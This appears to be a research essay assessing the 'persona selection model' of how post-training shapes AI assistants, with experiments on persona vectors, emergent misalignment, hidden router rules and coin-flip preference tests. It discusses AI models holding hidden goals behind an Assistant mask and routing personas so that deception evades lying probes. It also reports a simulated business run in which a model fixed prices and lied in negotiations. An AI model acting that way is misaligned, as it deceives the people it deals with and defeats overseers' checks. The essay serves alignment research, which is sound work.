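Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that fine-tuning selects among personas the base model has already learned. A base model learns to simulate a wide range of personas because predicting a novel or a forum discussion requires some idea of each speaker's beliefs, goals and manner. On their account, these personas include many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Training on a response gives more weight to the personas that would have given it and less weight to the others. We can then predict how the finished system will behave by asking what the Assistant would do.

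If z stands for a persona, the base model's probability of response y to prompt x is

p₀(y|x) = Σ_z p₀(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

In the strictest version of the idea, which Marks and colleagues call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, training changes only the weights of the personas, and it does so by Bayes' rule:

new weight of z ∝ old weight of z × probability that z would give the training responses

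Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong. In their model, post-training can teach new capabilities, such as the syntax for calling software tools, which no persona from pretraining would know. They also don't claim that the Assistant is the same in every context, or that it explains everything an AI system does.

The strict version limits how much training can change a model's outputs. If a persona has weight w in the base model, the base model gives every response at least w times the probability that the persona would. Turning the model completely into that persona therefore can't make any response more than 1/w times as likely as it was in the base model. The limit also applies to a whole conversation if the persona stays the same throughout. Zhu and colleagues trained a command-line agent whose successful runs became about 10^99 times more likely. Selection alone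 could explain this only if the selected persona's weight in the base model was about 10^-99 or less, which is no different in practice from the persona being absent. RL on long tasks therefore seems to do more than select a fixed persona, but training a model to be polite and helpful may not.

The context distillation that Askell and colleagues used fits the strict version better because it trains a model to match its own predictions under a prompt, which is almost by definition conditioning. Ordinary post-training does not use those predictions as its target.

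### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the activations of three released assistants: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. After a judge model removed the responses that didn't express the role, they averaged the activations of the rest to get a vector for each role.

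In all three models, these vectors varied most along a direction from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default responses lay close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for default responses minus the average for fully played roles.

Lu and colleagues tested whether this structure existed before post-training by running the released Gemma's responses through its base model. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models. They also added the released models' axes to the activations of base Gemma and base Llama 3.1 70B while those models continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end produced more descriptions of therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer mentions of religious purposes. They conclude that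 the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and became associated with being an AI during post-training.

Both tests use something from the post-trained model. In the first, the released Gemma wrote the text, so the result shows only that base Gemma distinguishes a jester's answers from a consultant's when it reads them. Running the same text through an untrained copy of Gemma would show how much of the match comes from the wording alone. In the second, the axis came from a post-trained model, and Kassem and colleagues showed that steering with such a direction can make a starting model endorse a false fact it had rejected. But the steered base models described human professionals, so the axis evidently didn't supply the whole Assistant character.

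The released models also depart from the character easily. Therapy-like conversations and those that pressed a model about its own nature moved its activations away from the Assistant end, while conversations about coding did not. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to act as a debugger, it said its name was Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Other characters evidently remain available after post-training, as the persona selection model predicts.

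### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors computed from an assistant's responses to prompts for a trait and for its opposite. As Marks and colleagues describe the results, adding a vector for evil or sycophancy produced that trait, and both prompts and fine-tuning could shift a model along the same vectors. A vector computed from the base model's own text would be better evidence that a trait comes from pretraining.

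Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to base models in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. At 17 points during the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, they had the model continue descriptions of a character named Alex, who wanted to cause harm in one version and was harmless in the other. They kept the continuations that a judge found coherent and in character, and used them to compute a vector for evil. They computed vectors for sycophancy, rudeness and humor in the same way.

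The first usable vectors appeared after only 0.22 percent of pretraining, and vectors from the base checkpoints still changed the behavior of the final post-trained model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so they kept changing. Steering toward evil reached about its maximum effect after roughly 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

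Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that post-training elicits personas. They acknowledge that they studied traits rather than whole characters. Three of their four traits are ones developers usually try to suppress. A base model's direction for evil can work in an assistant simply because post-training left it in place, and that doesn't explain where the assistant's patience or honesty came from.

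*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work equally well on base and instruction-tuned models, and presents this as evidence for persona selection. But a base model would need to recognize emotions to predict the text of an ordinary novel, whether or not it could simulate anyone like the Assistant.

### A whole character can be new when its traits are not

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, including values, that persist across everything one speaker writes. It describes a view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. If so, the combination could be new even if every fragment came from pretraining.

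If the Assistant has 20 traits, and each appears independently in half of the characters a base model simulates, then about one character in a million has all 20. Real traits are correlated, so the true share could be much higher. It could also be lower, because developers want some unusual combinations. Marks and colleagues note that some desired traits, such as comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, are rare in fiction. They recommend adding characters with these traits to the pretraining data, which suggests that the base model doesn't already simulate such characters well.

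The Assistant's traits may each be latent in the base model, even if the model has never combined them in one character. Testing one trait at a time can't show whether it has. To find out, researchers would need to describe the character to the base model, hold long conversations with it, and check whether the same simulated speaker stays patient, honest and calm about being switched off.

### Emergent misalignment

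The persona selection model may also explain why training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. A malicious programmer might write such code, so training on it gives more weight to malicious versions of the Assistant.

Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that fine-tuning GPT-4o into misalignment may have used an existing representation of a type of character. Several sparse autoencoder features became more active in misaligned versions of the model. The feature with the most control over misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Steering with it could increase or reduce the misaligned behavior. However, GPT-4o was already a post-trained assistant, so the experiment doesn't show what its base model would have done. Feature-based methods are also biased toward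 finding reused features.

Training on the same insecure code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned if the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. This result also fits the conditioning view especially well. A well-meaning programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

It is less clear that the conditioning view would have predicted emergent misalignment in advance. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. Suppose the base model gives a weight of 90 percent to a competent, well-meaning programmer who adds an unexplained vulnerability to 0.1 percent of answers, 9 percent to a careless one who does so in 10 percent, and 1 percent to a malicious one who does so in 50 percent. After one insecure answer, the careless programmer has a weight of 60 percent and the malicious one 34 percent.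 After two, the malicious programmer's weight rises to about 74 percent. But if the malicious programmer added vulnerabilities only as often as the careless one, the malicious programmer's weight would never exceed 10 percent, however many insecure examples the training data contained.

The view could therefore explain either outcome after the fact, given a suitable choice of numbers. Researchers could make it easier to refute by measuring the numbers before fine-tuning. They would give the base model a description of each kind of programmer, have it score the training data following each description, and use the scores to predict how fine-tuning will change the model.

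A malicious character should be willing to do harm on any subject, so the persona explanation doesn't by itself account for why the models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned behaved worst on questions close to their training data.

### Operating systems, shoggoths and routers

Even if the Assistant is a selected character, some other part of the model could have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this.

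On the operating-system view, the model is like a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. Post-training changes the Assistant's traits and may add something simple like a content filter, but it adds no new source of goals. If this is right, a suitable prompt should bring out most of the Assistant's behavior in the base model. Probe readings should also be similar when the Assistant deceives and when a fictional character does, and the post-trained model should continue ordinary documents much as the base model does.

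The shoggoth view is named after an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. In this view, the post-trained model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because this serves them. In ordinary conversations, such a model could give the same results on every behavioral test as a model that fits the operating system view. Its goals might be detectable in very unusual situations, or through mechanisms that have no counterpart in the base model.

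Marks and colleagues report some evidence against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file. In their experience, post-trained models usually continue such text much as base models do, without signs of coherent goals. This is evidence against the idea that a model pursues its goals everywhere, but not against the idea that it has goals it rarely has a reason to act on.

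The router view lies between these two. On this view, post-training adds a mechanism that chooses which persona responds, but each response still comes from an ordinary persona. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and switch personas if so. The system would then work to hold the user's attention even though none of its personas had that goal.

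### A new rule that single replies don't reveal

*R²A* (2026) separates a model's behavior into which persona the model selects and how that persona carries out the task, while noting that these needn't be separate parts of the model. A router changes only which persona is selected, so it is very hard to detect with most of the tests in the earlier sections.

Suppose a base model answers as either a playful persona or a serious one, chosen at random with equal probability for each reply. Half of its users prefer the playful persona and half prefer the serious one. Training adds a rule that selects the persona each user prefers. The base model already gave every possible reply at least half the probability that the preferred persona gives it, so no reply becomes more than twice as likely. For a reply of 200 tokens, a factor of two changes the perplexity by about 0.35 percent. If you draw two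 samples from the base model, at least one comes from the preferred persona 75 percent of the time. Each persona also still produces half of all replies after training.

Any test of single outputs would classify the behavior as latent, even though the base model had no tendency to match the persona to the user. Scoring a whole conversation is only slightly better. Over 20 replies to one user, the trained model uses the right persona every time, which the base model would do in about one in a million conversations. But a model that used the playful persona with everyone would produce equally large ratios without any rule for choosing a persona.

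Researchers can detect the rule by sorting many conversations by what the user prefers. In 100 conversations with one reply each, the base model picks the more engaging persona about 50 times, and the trained model picks it every time. If the rule worked only 70 percent of the time, the trained model would pick that persona about 70 times, and chance alone would produce 70 or more only about once in 25,000 experiments. Researchers have to sort by the right property, because sorting by subject would reveal no pattern if users' preferences were unrelated to subject.

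Comparing the two models' internals could also miss the rule. The base model may already represent both personas and the signs of a bored user, since predicting dialogue requires them. Only the connection between boredom and the choice of persona would be new. Researchers could test for this connection by adding the same boredom direction to both models' activations and checking whether the persona changes only in the trained model.

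Even a rule of this kind might belong to a character. An entertainer notices when people are bored and changes manner, and a base model might be able to imitate one. If a description of an entertainer made the base model match its manner to each user, the rule would have been latent under a suitable prompt. Otherwise, it would be more reasonable to say that training created it.

A router could also make deception harder to detect. In another example from Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a liar, or a router could switch from Alice, a persona who knows about events through 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Bob's denial is sincere, so a probe trained on lying characters might not flag it. Asking about the Olympics and an event from 2022 in the same message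 could distinguish the two, because Bob wouldn't know about either, while the liar would have no reason to deny knowing about the 2022 event.

### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues found a preference that a single output would not have revealed. They wrote messages in which a user offers an AI two tasks and flips a coin to decide between them. In one message, heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The text ends just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time.

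The coin-flip test paired each of five tasks that the model prefers with each of five that it tries to avoid. Each pair appeared with both assignments of heads and tails, making 50 prompts, so that a general bias toward the word "heads" would cancel out. The test compared only the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", ignoring all other continuations. Across the prompts, the post-trained model assigned much more than half of the two words' combined probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50 percent.

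As in the router example, no single answer is surprising, because "heads" started with about half of the probability and could at most double. The preference appears only across many prompts, and only if you know which task each outcome leads to.

The model was continuing the user's message rather than the Assistant's reply. A pure predictor that had learned only what the Assistant is like would have no basis for predicting that a user's coin would land in the Assistant's favor. The result counts against the strict conditioning view but is consistent with each of the broader views. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have carried over into everything the model writes. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. The model may also have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues don't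 think the experiment decides between these explanations.

The 50 prompts contain only ten different tasks, and the experiment compares only one post-trained model with its base. The preference may also be narrower than it looks. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting, it changed the subject every time. In the water supply example, the model may also have been avoiding dangerous text rather than choosing a task it preferred. Repeating the experiment with pairs of harmless tasks would help separate the two explanations.

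Researchers could also test whether the pattern was latent under a suitable prompt. They would tell the base model which tasks the AI likes and that the AI is always lucky, then see whether the coin tends to land in favor of those tasks. If it did, the base model could at least write this kind of story, although the prompt would have supplied the preferences.

### Is the Assistant like other characters?

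Some critics object to treating the Assistant as one simulated character among many. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses an online debate in which the philosopher David Chalmers said that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than merely role-playing it. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, asked whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript would then be realizing Kennedy.

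The essay argues that the Assistant is a far more accurate description of the system than Kennedy is. A model that believes it is Kennedy will soon find that it can't make a phone call or sign a check, and that it knows far more programming languages than Kennedy did, whereas one that believes it is an AI assistant will find the users, files and code interpreters it expects. This evidence could gradually turn the Assistant from an arbitrary role into a model of the system itself, especially during RL, when the model acts and sees the results. The essay predicts that it would be hard to train a model on many coding tasks and have it still believe it was a president in the 1960s.

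On this view, finding that the Assistant and Kennedy share most of their representations is weak evidence that they are the same kind of thing. The essay compares this to a man who comes to believe he is Jesus. His brain would probably represent the world much as it did before. The differences might be subtle, and would be more likely to appear in how well he could predict his own behavior.

The ability to detect injected concepts gives this objection some support. No human character in the pretraining data could report on a transformer's activations, and the base models tested couldn't do so reliably either. Marks and colleagues could say that the model has learned a new fact about what the Assistant can do, as it did with the syntax for tools. That is consistent with their account, but the more new abilities the Assistant acquires, the less "selection" explains. A useful test would be to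 give the same post-trained model the detection task while it plays Kennedy. If it did much worse, the ability would seem to be tied to the Assistant.

Minder and colleagues found some features only in a chat model, which also suggests that the Assistant isn't entirely inherited from the base model. Marks and colleagues note that these are less than 1 percent of the features in that study, but accept that post-training teaches something new. They say they can't yet tell whether the new features extend the Assistant persona or belong to something learned from scratch.

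### A selected character can be an agent

Post-training can create an agent by selecting a character the base model could already simulate. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean roughly having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. In a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and tried to maximize profits, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Even if post-training had only selected a ruthless businessperson from the characters in the base model, the resulting system would still pursue profit. So evidence that a character came from pretraining isn't evidence that it lacks goals or that its goals are harmless.

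Whether post-training makes a new agent depends partly on what counts as the agent. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users interact with quasi-agents, which have something like beliefs and desires, and that each is tied to the memory of a particular conversation. On this view, every conversation starts a new agent, and training only determines what it will be like. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) think that a persona may also be a reasonable candidate for the agent. If the agent is a persona, the tests for latent behavior apply more directly, because researchers can check whether the base model already simulated that persona.

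Post-training could also produce an agent without selecting any character. Through RL, networks that start from random weights can learn to play Go at a superhuman level without human examples or personas. Marks and colleagues think training can more easily adapt personas that a language model already has, at least while developers train it on conversations. They expect much more post-training to leave more room for goals outside any persona, although they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate as post-training grew during 2025. Repeating the coin-flip experiment at intervals during a long RL run would show when such a preference appears and whether it keeps growing after the Assistant's own behavior stops changing.
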